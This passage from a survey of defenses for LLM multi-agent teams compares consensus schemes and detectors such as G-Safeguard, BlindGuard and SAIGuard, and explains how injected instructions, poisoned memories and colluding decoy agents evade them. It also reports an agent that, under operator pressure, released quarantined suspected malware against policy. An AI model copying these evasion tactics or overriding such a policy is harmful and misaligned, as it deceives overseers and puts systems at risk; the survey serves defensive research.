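| Maths (Hendrycks MATH) | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| Maths (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | 500 | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30 | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
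| Competition maths (HMMT-25), three adversaries | GPT-5.6-sol | 30 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

The averages include the adversaries, which were always wrong, so the highest possible score was 86% with one adversary and 57% with three. Three of the tests had only 30 questions, too few to interpret differences of a few points. But one adversary was enough to make CP-WBFT's score collapse, and the drop is far too large to be chance.

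Self-Anchored Consensus looks weaker when compared with no communication at all. On HMMT-25, the GPT-5.6-sol agents answered every question correctly before reading any messages and 93% afterwards. The GPT-5 agents went from 83% to 82% on the commonsense questions, and the GPT-4o-mini agents from 81% to 78% on the 100 maths problems. In these tests the method mainly limited the damage from listening to others. It brought clearer gains on MATH-500, where the strong agents improved from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%.

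An answer to an unrelated question is also easy to recognise as wrong. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that such filters were only partly effective against a trained persuader, but that adversarially training the honest agents largely restored their accuracy.

The method depends on how well the receiver can judge an answer. Lee and colleagues point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, drop them and stay wrong. A team can lose a correct minority answer this way. An agent that lacks the necessary information may instead be unable to tell good answers from bad ones. Without the operator's records, the analyst could only score both 12,000 and 1,200 as uncertain. If it was equally unsure of its own figure, neither score would be lower than its own, and the filter would drop nothing.

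### Choosing an answer without a leader

Many classical protocols have a leader that proposes a value for the other nodes to accept or reject. With language models, a malicious leader can waste a lot of time, because each failed proposal requires another round of slow model calls. The nodes can also accept a mediocre answer from an honest leader without reading better ones.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) introduces DecentLLMs, a system that avoids both problems by having no leader. Worker agents answer the question in parallel, and evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The system combines the scores for each answer with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the evaluators' scores. A few extreme scores move it much less than they would move an average. The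 system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two kinds of leader-based voting. Jo and Park estimated the leader-based scores without running those systems. They assumed the leader's answer would rank about a third of the way down in one system and halfway down in the other, so the size of the advantage largely reflects that assumption. The claim about speed is more convincing. The evaluators needed about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were malicious, whereas in leader-based voting each consecutive malicious leader adds at least one more round.

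For one question, Jo and Park added to eight honest evaluators a varying number of malicious ones, which gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to every other worker. The system chose a correct answer with up to six malicious evaluators, but with seven, still a minority of the 15, it chose the malicious worker's answer. The honest evaluators had scored that answer low because it contained advertising and altered numbers, so a more plausible false answer might win with fewer malicious evaluators.

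The honest evaluators also made mistakes. On the same question, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, ahead of two correct ones at 80.4 and 55.6. GPT-4o gave 94 points to one wrong answer and 82 to the correct answer that eventually won. The geometric median limits the influence of a few dishonest evaluators, but it can't correct an error that most evaluators share.

### When all the copies make the same mistake

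Shared errors are a problem for every system in this section. The 3f + 1 bound holds whatever causes the faults, but a developer has to choose f, usually by assuming that nodes fail independently. He and Yu consider this assumption unsafe for language models, since agents from the same model family can fail on the same question.

Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of misreading the ridership table. If the errors are independent, a group of seven agents, which can tolerate two faults, has a 2.6% chance of exceeding that limit. For 31 agents, which can tolerate ten, the chance is about 0.01%. But if all the agents are copies of one model and always make the same mistake, the chance is 10% for both groups. Adding copies would then raise the cost without making the group safer. If one agent did read the table correctly while the others misread it, a filter that removes outliers would remove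 that agent.

He and Yu therefore estimate how often each pair of agents fails on the same cases, and treat agents from one model family as highly correlated unless good evidence shows otherwise. In their system, a panel of agents with different models and roles decides whether to approve changes to cloud infrastructure. The system extends software from OpenKedge, with which He and Yu are affiliated. In tests, a single agent approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The panel also had vetoes and weighted votes, so variety among the models may explain only part of the improvement. Variety can also make a group less accurate, as Ning and colleagues found when they mixed models in a fact-checking debate.

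The number of faulty agents can also grow during a run. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how one compromised agent can exploit other agents' trust to take over a whole network. An attacker could instead exceed the limit on faulty agents from the start by running many agents under false identities.

Ordinary errors can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues count an agent as Byzantine if it passes on a wrong answer, even by mistake. By that definition, a five-agent mesh with one faulty agent starts within the 3f + 1 bound, which allows five nodes only one fault. But in the epidemic model that Xie and colleagues fitted, an average of about two and a half of the five agents hold the false claim after one round.

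## Can the pattern of messages reveal a faulty agent?

Byzantine protocols tolerate a few faulty agents without identifying them. Graph-based detectors try to identify them by treating agents as the nodes of a graph and messages as the links, then looking for an agent whose messages don't fit with the rest. In tests where attackers pushed wrong answers, such detectors caught between about half and nearly all of the attackers. But the detectors had no evidence about the questions themselves. They reacted to unusual wording or disagreement, so they can miss a false claim that is worded normally and that other agents don't dispute.

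### From messages to suspicion scores

The detector first turns each message into an embedding, the kind of vector (a list of numbers) that ARGUS also uses to compare texts. A graph neural network then computes a new vector for each agent from its own vector and those of the agents it reads. Repeating this step brings in information from agents two links away, then three. A final step converts each agent's vector into a suspicion score. Training sets the weights in all these calculations.

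Suppose five agents, A to E, look up the ridership of the bus line and read one another's answers. A to D report 1,200. E reports 12,000 and adds that the figure is certainly right and everyone should adopt it. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, but here each vector is a single number measuring how strongly the message urges readers to agree. The network subtracts the average of the other four agents' numbers from each agent's own number.

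| Agent | Own value | Average of the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.15 | +0.75 |

If the network has learned that attackers tend to be pushy, it gives E a high score, and the system cuts E's outgoing links before the next round. The ridership figure did not affect the score. If E had stated 12,000 as plainly as A stated 1,200, its difference would have been −0.05, and E would have looked like the other agents.

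### G-Safeguard: learning from labeled attacks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, trained a detector of this kind on discussions between GPT-4o-mini agents, labeling each agent as attacked or normal. They varied the questions and how densely the agents were connected. The detector learned to predict the labels from the agents' answers and the messages on each link. In use, it scores every agent after each round, and the system cuts the outgoing links of any it flags. Like any pruning, this comes too late for agents that have already accepted the claim.

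The researchers tested three kinds of attack. In the first, they gave the attacker a wrong answer and told it to persuade the others with reasons or, for maths problems, to contradict the other agents even when they were right. In the second, the attacker found an instruction hidden in a tool's output and passed it on. In the third, they put false messages into the attacker's memory. The attack success rate is the share of agents that answer wrongly or behave maliciously. The table shows this rate after three rounds, without and with G-Safeguard, averaged over five models.

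| Attack and test set | Chain | Tree | Star | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, CSQA (common sense) | 48% → 29% | 48% → 31% | 55% → 29% | 54% → 29% |
| Instructions, MMLU (general knowledge) | 38% → 16% | 33% → 16% | 36% → 15% | 43% → 15% |
| Instructions, GSM8K (school maths) | 11% → 8% | 10% → 7% | 10% → 7% | 10% → 7% |
| Tools, InjecAgent | 37% → 30% | 41% → 29% | 40% → 21% | 32% → 22% |
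| Memory, PoisonRAG | 31% → 18% | 31% → 15% | 35% → 18% | 30% → 16% |

The CSQA row understates the defense's effect, because about a quarter of the agents answered incorrectly there before any discussion. G-Safeguard prevented most of the errors that discussion added. Topology made little difference to the final rates on the question sets. On CSQA, the defense lowered the rate more in the star and random networks, mainly because their rates were higher without it. The paper's abstract reports that G-Safeguard recovered over 40% of performance, but this is close to the best case, a star of DeepSeek-V3 agents in which the rate fell from 74% to 29%.

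Tool attacks gave the least consistent results. With GPT-4o-mini, the model that produced the training conversations, the defense lowered the rate from between 26% and 48% to about 3% or 4%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rate was 3 to 8 points higher with the defense in all four topologies, and with DeepSeek-V3 it was higher in two. The detector may have learned how GPT-4o-mini in particular behaves when it passes on a hidden instruction.

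G-Safeguard transferred better to larger groups. After training on groups of eight, it worked on groups of 20 to 80 agents without retraining, because a graph neural network applies the same calculation to every agent. After three rounds, 23% to 51% of agents in undefended groups had gone wrong, compared with 0% to 12% in defended groups.

### BlindGuard: learning from normal conversations

Developers rarely have labeled examples of the next attack, so Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the detector in *BlindGuard* only on conversations without attackers. For each agent, the detector combines three vectors: the agent's own answer, the average of its neighbours' answers, and the average of the whole group.

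To create something abnormal to learn from, the researchers disturbed the vectors of randomly chosen agents:

x′ = x + α‖x‖u

Here x is the original vector, ‖x‖ is its length, and u is a random vector of length 1. With α at 0.8, the disturbance is 80% as long as the original vector. Training pulls the undisturbed agents' vectors together and pushes the disturbed ones away. In use, an agent's suspicion score rises as its average similarity to the rest of the group falls.

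Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors using GPT-4o-mini agents. They measured detection by AUC, which is normally the chance that a randomly chosen attacker gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound agent. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The table shows averages over the four topologies.

| Attack and test set | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, G-Safeguard | Attack success, BlindGuard | AUC, G-Safeguard | AUC, BlindGuard |
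|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, CSQA | 42% | 19% | 25% | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| Instructions, MMLU | 38% | 18% | 22% | 98.9% | 85.2% |
| Instructions, GSM8K | 12% | 6% | 8% | 98.7% | 68.7% |
| Tools, InjecAgent | 44% | 7% | 15% | 99.6% | 86.3% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 23% | 4% | 8% | 99.7% | 82.7% |
| Memory, CSQA | 25% | 5% | 8% | 95.1% | 74.7% |

Each group had exactly three attackers, and the system always flagged the three agents with the highest scores and cut them off. For every attacker it missed, it cut off a sound agent instead. The published values fit an AUC calculated from these flags in groups of eight agents. If so, BlindGuard's 78.9% on CSQA means it caught about 74% of the attackers and cut off about 16% of the sound agents.

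A real system would not have the advantage of knowing how many agents are attackers. When Miao and colleagues let BlindGuard flag only two agents per group on MMLU, the average attack success rate rose from 22% to 28%. When they used a fixed score cut-off instead of a fixed number of flags, results on CSQA were about the same for chains and trees, but the success rate of memory attacks in stars rose from 9% to 16%.

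G-Safeguard's near-perfect scores depend on training it on the same kind of attack it is tested on. When it was trained on false instructions and tested on false memories, its average AUC on CSQA fell from 95% to 61%, while BlindGuard scored 76%. By the same calculation as above, G-Safeguard caught about half of the attackers, compared with the 38% expected from picking three of the eight agents at random. The attack success rate was 15% with G-Safeguard and 9% with BlindGuard.

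Miao and colleagues also tested collusion. One attacker wrote something unrelated to the question to draw the detector's attention while the other two argued for the wrong answer. In chains, stars and random networks, attack success averaged 33% without a defense, 20% with G-Safeguard and 18% with BlindGuard. This was a mild test because the decoy was itself an attacker, and after flagging it the system still had enough flags for the other two. Several decoys or fewer flags would make the tactic more dangerous.

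Neither detector noticeably reduced accuracy on CSQA questions when there was no attack. Undefended groups scored 90% in one set-up and 100% in the other, and groups with either detector scored within two points of that. The scores move in steps that suggest 60 questions per condition, so two points is about one question. Cutting off a few sound agents also mattered little because each agent could answer these questions alone. In the bus-line team, by contrast, cutting off the research agent would remove the only source of ridership data.

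### XG-Guard: looking at single words

When a whole message is represented by a single vector, a short malicious passage in an otherwise ordinary answer can go unnoticed. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces XG-Guard, which computes a vector for every token as well as for the whole message. It averages the agents' message vectors to get one theme for the conversation and their token vectors to get another. It then gives each agent two scores, which measure how far its message and its tokens are from these themes.

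XG-Guard is trained to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and to separate it from the theme of another. The theme adapts to the topic, so a discussion of bus fares doesn't look abnormal just because the training conversations were about something else.

The two scores can conflict. Tokens react strongly to suspicious phrases, and a few attackers can shift the token theme so far that sound agents look unusual. XG-Guard therefore combines the standardised scores as

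score = s + Cov(s, w) × w

where s is the message score, w is the token score, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if agents with a high score on one measure tend to have a high score on the other. If the two scores rank the agents in opposite orders, the covariance is negative and reverses the token score.

Across the same six attack tests, XG-Guard's average AUC ranged from 90% to 99%, compared with 67% to 86% for BlindGuard and 96% to nearly 100% for G-Safeguard in the same runs. XG-Guard thus came close to G-Safeguard without using any labeled attacks. For false instructions on MMLU in a tree network, the full method's AUC was 92%. It fell to 78% without the tokens and to 67% when the two scores were simply averaged. For tool attacks, averaging the scores gave 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

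XG-Guard can also highlight the words that led to a high score, which helps a developer see why it flagged an agent. In one case these included "should be accepted as accurate", and in another "find the personal details". XG-Guard sometimes highlights punctuation too, because the embedding model stores information about nearby words in the vector of a comma or full stop.

The first phrase is evidence that an agent is trying to persuade, but an honest agent with the operator's records might write the same thing. The theme isn't a reliable guide to the truth either. Pan and colleagues assume that most agents are sound, but if most had accepted 12,000 riders, the average would reflect that figure.

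### Tracing influence back from the final answer

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at how agents react to a message. A separate language model reads each message with the recipient's response and gives the pair a score g of 1 for agreement, −1 for disagreement or 0 for neither. GPT-4o gave the same score as human annotators on 98% of 50 sample pairs.

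The method then works backward from the team's decision. In the last round, an agent scores 1 if its answer matches the decision and −1 if it doesn't. For earlier rounds, the contribution of agent i is

S(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ gᵢⱼ S(j)

where the sum runs over the k agents that read its message and S(j) is each reader's score in the next round. The method averages each agent's contributions over all rounds. It then calculates the average distance between that result and the other agents' results, and flags the agent if the distance is at least 1.5.

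Suppose the same five agents exchange messages for two rounds. In the first round, A to D answer 1,200 and E answers 12,000. If no agent changes its answer, the team decides on 1,200. All four readers of E's message reject it and score 1, so E's first-round contribution is −1. If E instead persuades B, C and D, the team decides on 12,000 and only A still answers 1,200.

| Agent | E fails: contribution | E fails: distance | E succeeds: contribution | E succeeds: distance |
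|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | −1 | 1.25 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| E | −1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.25 |

The method catches E only when the attack fails. Lowering the threshold to 1.25 would also catch E when the attack succeeds, but it would flag A too, the only agent that is still right. The calculation contains no information about which figure is true, so if the first row of answers had been wrong and E's right, the numbers would be the same and the method would cut off the one agent with the correct figure.

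Most attacks in the experiments probably resembled the first case. When five GPT-4o agents all reviewed one another's answers, an attack lowered MMLU accuracy from 88% to only 76%, so the agents usually still reached the right answer. The method identified the attacker 91% of the time and raised accuracy to 85%. Wu and colleagues argue that successful attacks also stand out because the attacker's contribution becomes unusually high. The example suggests that this may not be enough when most agents switch to the attacker's answer.

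The method identified 96% of attackers at a threshold of 1.3 and about 93% at 1.5, but only 47% at 1.7. The team's accuracy was highest at 1.5, because the 1.3 threshold also removed useful links.

Detection was 6 to 8 points lower when the method used only the raw agreement scores instead of tracing influence through the whole discussion. When the researchers varied the attack, the attacked agents and the network during a test, the method still identified 92% to 94% of attackers, compared with 83% to 84% for G-Safeguard.

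Detection fell to 81% or 82% when the researchers gave attackers the network's layout, the scoring method and the current scores. Final accuracy dropped by only 2 or 3 points, partly because when the system missed the attacker, it sometimes cut off an agent the attacker had misled.

### SAIGuard: checking a message before delivery

The detectors described so far run only after agents have written their answers. By then, an agent may already have sent private data through a tool. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a message would affect the group before any agent receives it.

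They look at the whole group because of a small pilot study, in which they attacked a tool used by one of six agents and compared the agents' vectors with those from a normal run. No single agent's vector changed by more than 3%, but the vector for the whole system changed by 52%. Signs of an attack that are too weak to notice in one agent may therefore be visible in the group.

SAIGuard attaches the vector of an incoming message to the vector of its intended recipient. A two-layer graph neural network then estimates how the message's effect would spread, without running a language model. A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the resulting vectors. It reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so SAIGuard treats a message as risky if the reconstruction error for any one agent or for the whole group exceeds the corresponding threshold. Each threshold is the median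 error in normal runs plus about four and a half times the median distance from that median.

SAIGuard blocks risky messages from outside the team. If somebody has altered a message between two non-faulty agents, SAIGuard deletes it and has the sender rewrite it. Both agents stay in the team, which avoids some of the damage from pruning.

The next table shows attack success rates in groups of eight GPT-4o-mini agents, averaged over four topologies. In question tasks, an attack succeeds if it leads the team to a wrong answer or to the one the attacker wanted. In tool tasks, it succeeds if a sound agent carries out the attacker's instruction. These definitions differ from G-Safeguard's, so the rates are comparable only within the table.

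| Attack | No defense | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False instructions | 19.3% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Tools | 54.1% | 18.1% | 28.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Memory | 51.2% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
| Messages altered in transit | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 17.4% | 20.3% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

Average task accuracy was 89.8% with SAIGuard and 80.1% with XG-Guard, the next best. Most of SAIGuard's lead came from memory attacks. Against false instructions, it was hardly better than XG-Guard.

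In this comparison, SAIGuard also has information that the other detectors lack. When an attack targets an agent, SAIGuard checks the malicious input before the agent acts on it and replaces it with a harmless one, so the agent acts as an ordinary team member. The other detectors have only the answers that the agent writes after it has been attacked. Text that tells an agent to mislead its colleagues is probably easier to recognise than a misleading answer, so SAIGuard's lead doesn't show that it is better at judging messages between agents. SAIGuard could not help in the same way when a research agent misreads a table, because there is no malicious input to replace.

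The simulation added less than the overall results suggest. On the memory attacks, SAIGuard's F1 score for identifying harmful inputs was 98.7% with the simulation and 96.0% without it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from checking inputs early.

### What do the detectors measure?

Miao and colleagues tested how much BlindGuard gained from its training and its view of the network. They removed both and used an off-the-shelf embedding model to measure how similar each agent's answer was to the others. For false instructions on CSQA, this gave an average AUC of 70%, compared with 79% for BlindGuard. For false memories, it gave 73%, compared with 75%. Most of BlindGuard's ability to find attackers in these tests therefore came from spotting answers that differed from the rest.

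BlindGuard's mistakes fit this explanation. In one question, the agents had to calculate the chance that a student would need to hand in his homework. Some attackers stayed on topic and added plausible objections, such as that substitute teachers often collect homework anyway. BlindGuard missed them because they used the same vocabulary as the other agents' answers. It also flagged sound agents that laid out the calculation in an unusual format or made an extra assumption.

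Attack success can fall even when the detector flags the wrong agent. In one star-shaped group, BlindGuard flagged the central agent, which was not faulty. This still stopped the false answer, because the outer agents could reach one another only through the centre.

Detectors vary in how well they catch a false answer written in a normal style. Wu and colleagues tested an attacker that copied other agents' answers and slightly changed their meaning. G-Safeguard identified the attacker 81% to 83% of the time, and their own method did so 94% to 95% of the time. Their method measures disagreement directly, and a small change in wording can provoke disagreement even when it barely changes the vector. But this works only if readers can recognise the error. Readers often could on MMLU questions, but the analyst in the bus-line team could not.

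Miao and colleagues tried something similar by showing attackers the correct answer and telling them to imitate its reasoning while defending the wrong one. BlindGuard's average AUC on CSQA stayed at 79%. They conclude that BlindGuard can detect subtle attacks, but they don't report whether the instruction made the attackers' answers any closer to normal ones. They acknowledge elsewhere that it may miss attacks designed to stay close to normal messages.

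Only G-Safeguard trained on labeled attacks, so the others cannot simply have memorised the attacks in the tests. Some of their settings may still suit those tests unusually well, because Pan and colleagues used different training settings for different attack sets, and Wu and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.5 by comparing results. BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard also reused much of G-Safeguard's attack design, so their results are weak evidence of how they would perform against attackers with a different approach.

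Most of these tests also gave several agents the same question, which makes an unusual answer easy to spot. In the bus-line team, each agent has a different job, so the research agent's list of figures should look nothing like the writing agent's recommendation. A detector could learn what is normal for each role, but it would still need a basis for flagging 12,000 rather than 1,200. Two reports that differed only in this figure would have very similar vectors.

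## What should be done with an agent once it is flagged?

Most of the detectors just described silence a flagged agent by cutting its outgoing links. In experiments that compared ways of handling flagged agents, correcting or replacing the agent usually worked better than silencing it. But these experiments mostly used agents that all answered the same question, so the team could spare any one of them. The choice is harder when the flagged agent has information that no other agent has.

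### Six responses

Suppose four coding agents are speeding up an online shop: a planner, a programmer, a tester and a database specialist. Only the specialist has access to the live database. A detector flags the specialist after it writes, "The orders table has 40 million rows. The customer column has no index. You can delete orders older than two years because no other table refers to them."

If the flag is right, the last sentence is false, because the invoices table refers to those orders and deleting them would damage the shop's accounts. If the flag is wrong, all three sentences are true, and the detector reacted only to the unusual vocabulary.

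| Response | What the team loses if the flag was wrong | What remains dangerous if it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Tag the specialist's messages as doubtful | Some time, if colleagues recheck true statements | The programmer may delete the orders anyway |
| Give the messages less weight | Agents that have never seen the database can outvote the specialist | No other agent has a view on the invoices, so even a low weight may decide |
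| Correct the messages | A true statement, if the corrector replaces it with a false one | Errors that the corrector misses |
| Let the specialist read but not write | All further information about the database | Its earlier messages, and any database commands it can still run |
| Replace the specialist | What it had learned during the task | The same error, if the replacement inherits a false memory or a faulty tool |
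| Cut the specialist off completely | Its information, and its ability to follow the work | Colleagues that already believe the claim |

Tagging alone is probably weak, since the message filter barely contained planted claims when it checked them without blocking.

Pruning a flagged agent often still lets it read other agents' messages. Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard's pruning as cutting links in both directions, but their formula removes only the flagged agent's outgoing messages. In *MedSentry* (2025), a study of medical teams, the system isolates an agent differently depending on the topology. With a central leader, it drops the agent's messages to the leader but still delivers the leader's instructions. With a shared pool of messages, it revokes the agent's write access and deletes its earlier contributions. In the shop, this deletion would remove the false claim about the orders,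 but also the correct row count and the warning about the index.

A system can also restrict an agent's permissions instead of its messages. Under the default settings of *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8 and loses 30% of its current score with each anomaly. It loses write access after two anomalies in a row, and after three the system confines it to an isolated sandbox. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) recalculates every permission at each step and sets a separate trust threshold for each. The specialist could then lose the right to delete rows but still answer questions. However, the programmer could still delete the orders on the specialist's advice.

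### Replacing attackers and correcting the agents they misled

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers from infected agents, which are not under the attacker's control but switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. In the shop, the programmer becomes infected when it accepts that the old orders can be removed. In a pilot test, attackers acted for one round before any defense began. After three rounds, attack success was 11% higher for memory attacks and 30% higher for tool attacks if the defense treated only the attackers and not the infected agents.

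INFA-Guard's detector works like G-Safeguard's, but it also compares each agent's answer with its answer in the previous round, and it estimates separately whether the agent is an attacker and whether it is infected. An infected agent must have picked up the error from a neighbour. If the detector labels an agent infected but has flagged none of its neighbours, it either clears that agent or flags the most suspicious neighbour. This can expose a hidden attacker, but a mistake about the programmer could also lead the detector to flag the specialist wrongly.

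The system replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that looks least likely to be an attacker, and the copy keeps that agent's role, memory and tools. This suits a group in which every agent answers the same question. In a coding team, however, it might replace the database specialist with a second tester, which would have no access to the database. If an agent is infected, it stays in the team and a language model rewrites its reply.

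The table shows the share of GPT-4o-mini agents that answered wrongly or behaved maliciously after three rounds, in randomly connected groups. AgentXposed questions suspicious agents and, in this version, removes those it classifies as malicious.

| Attack and test set | No defense | AgentXposed, removal | G-Safeguard, links cut | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, CSQA | 59.3% | 49.0% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
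| Instructions, MMLU | 41.0% | 40.7% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Instructions, GSM8K | 18.0% | 35.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tools, InjecAgent | 67.5% | 50.3% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Memory, PoisonRAG | 38.3% | 25.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

Zhou and colleagues do not separately report how often the detector was right. There was some recovery under tool attacks, where the rate fell from 6.2% after the first round to 2.1% after the third. In the other four tests it fell by about one percentage point or not at all, so most of the benefit came by the end of the first round.

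Some of that benefit may come from the model that rewrites the replies, GPT-4o, which was stronger than the agents and was instructed to "give the correct answer". AgentXposed allows a cleaner comparison because its two versions detect suspicious agents in the same way, but one removes them and the other guides them back to the task. Averaged over the five tests, both versions left about 40% of agents wrong or malicious, compared with 45% without a defense. Whether a system removes or guides the agents it flags makes little difference if its detector misses most attackers.

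*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a smaller advantage for INFA-Guard over pruning. Across four topologies and five attacks, the average attack success rate was 19% with INFA-Guard and 21% with G-Safeguard, which uses pruning. INFA-Guard was clearly better only against memory attacks.

PropGuard, the competing system in that test, looks for the point where false information entered and repairs it, for example by clearing a false memory or running a tool again. The agents that depended on the information then redo their work. When pruning replaced this repair and detection stayed the same, the share of tasks with a correct or safe outcome fell from 83% to 77% for false instructions, from 97% to 87% for tool attacks, and from 93% to 85% for memory attacks. These percentages are consistent with 60 tasks per attack, which would mean that 15 more of the 180 tasks ended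 correctly or safely with repair than with pruning. This is better evidence against pruning than the comparison of INFA-Guard with G-Safeguard, because only the response to flagged agents changed.

*Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) restarts the conversation instead of punishing an agent. Restarting raised success in one game by up to 10 percentage points. However, redoing the work can't undo some actions, such as deleting orders. In another game, where actions were irreversible, the agents could only repeat the latest discussion.

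### Correcting single sentences

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, studied attackers that help one another. Each attacker reads its allies' latest replies, then endorses their argument if it is strong and otherwise adds a new one. Groups of five agents with two such attackers answered 30% of questions correctly, compared with 36% when the attackers worked independently.

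Their defense, STAR, splits each message into sentences. A language model reads them with the question and labels each one true or false, with a confidence between 0 and 1. For each sentence it labels false, the model summarises the error and writes a correct statement. STAR then adds up the confidences of the sentences labelled false to get the agent's suspicion score. If the score exceeds 0.3, STAR adds the corrections to the message, keeps the rest, and excludes the agent from the final vote. The programmer would still learn about the row count and the missing index.

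Like ARGUS, STAR relies on the model's own knowledge, so it would probably not notice a false claim about a private database. It can also miss part of an argument. In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The correct answer was "concert", but the attacker argued for "building". STAR rewrote the attacker's conclusion but let through an earlier sentence saying that the band needed power "because the building itself requires a power supply".

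The next table shows the share of questions that groups under cooperative attack answered correctly, averaged over three models.

| Defense | MMLU | CSQA | LogiQA (logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 26% | 18% |
| G-Safeguard, isolates agents | 71% | 49% | 57% |
| STAR, exclusion from the vote only | 60% | 38% | 30% |
| STAR, correction only | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| STAR, both | 81% | 72% | 56% |

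Correcting messages helped much more than excluding agents from the vote. On the logic questions, isolating agents worked about as well as STAR, perhaps because an argument can consist of true sentences and still lead to a false conclusion. The comparison doesn't show how much keeping the true sentences helped, since STAR and G-Safeguard also use different methods to find suspects. STAR's model may also have worked out the answer and passed it on as a correction. Luo and colleagues did not test a version of STAR that discards whole messages.

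*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that attackers can provoke excessive automatic corrections that damage sound content, and that a log which only counts corrections won't show the damage. The system should therefore keep the original sentence next to its replacement.

Asking the flagged agent to fix its own mistake can also go wrong. In a test from *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), suspected malware was in quarantine, and policy required a confirmed verdict from the vendor before its release. An operator cited an untracked report that the files were harmless, blamed the agent for the quarantine and ordered it to restore them. One agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol gave in after renewed pressure and started a helper agent to restore the files. Asking the database specialist for the query and its result would be safer than telling it that its claim was wrong.

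### Silencing or recasting

*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HalluProp, a system that runs before any agent writes a message and estimates which agents are likely to make mistakes. It compares each agent's role description with the question and estimates how errors would spread over the links between agents. The agent it ranked most likely to fail gave a wrong answer 84% of the time.

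The researchers tried two responses to this agent. They either removed its outgoing links, so that it could read messages but not send them, or gave it a new role as a "cautious, critical, and fact-checking assistant" and told it to correct any errors in the conversation. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the links removed and 67.6% with the new role. The new role was better in all twelve combinations of four models and three question sets, by 1.4 to 6.5 points.

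This test favoured recasting because many of the original role descriptions were deliberately bad. Some contained irrelevant sentences, assigned the wrong field of expertise or encouraged biased decisions. The new role replaced these instructions, removing a likely cause of the error. The agents also all answered the same question, so the team lost no special skill when one became a checker. Recasting would not repair a false memory or a faulty tool, and an attacker that controls the agent could ignore the new role.

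### Choosing a response

Whether to silence an agent depends on how likely the flag is to be right, how much harm a false message would do, and how much the team needs the agent. If p is the probability that the flag is right, H the harm from letting a false message through, and C the cost of losing a sound contribution, silencing is better than doing nothing if

p > C / (C + H).

If a team has several testers, wrongly silencing one might do a tenth as much harm as letting a harmful message through, so silencing a flagged tester would make sense if the chance that it is faulty is above 9%. Wrongly silencing the only database specialist might do as much harm as the message, so the chance would have to be above 50%. If one agent in twenty is faulty, a detector about as accurate as BlindGuard was on CSQA is right in only about 20% of its flags, which would be enough to justify silencing one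 of several testers but not the specialist.

A milder response suits the specialist. The system could block the deletion and check the claim about the invoices directly in the database, while letting the rest of the message through. If the specialist turns out to be malicious, it would be better to replace it with a new agent that has the same role and database access but a clean memory than to leave the position empty. Replacement also makes sense for a hub, because silencing it would cut the outer agents off from one another.

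Waiting may be enough for an ordinary mistake. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents corrected many of their errors without help, typically within two steps. Tagging is therefore reasonable if nobody can act irreversibly in the meantime.

Permanent removal needs stronger evidence than one flag. In *To trust or not to trust* (2025), the system removes an agent only after flagging more than 80% of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries. This rule caught every attacker in the tests and removed no sound agents when there was no attack. But an attacker that lies half the time could stay indefinitely, so the system also needs a filter for individual messages.

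### Can an isolated agent return?

No published study seems to have isolated a flagged agent, readmitted it and measured the result. The 2026 survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* finds that research on isolating agents from one another, and on recovering from attacks on stored information, is less systematic than research on other attacks.

The closest proposal concerns agents that fail without malice. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that hallucinates in one round may contribute something important later, and that permanently pruning the agent would lose that contribution. Its system therefore updates each agent's state between rounds.

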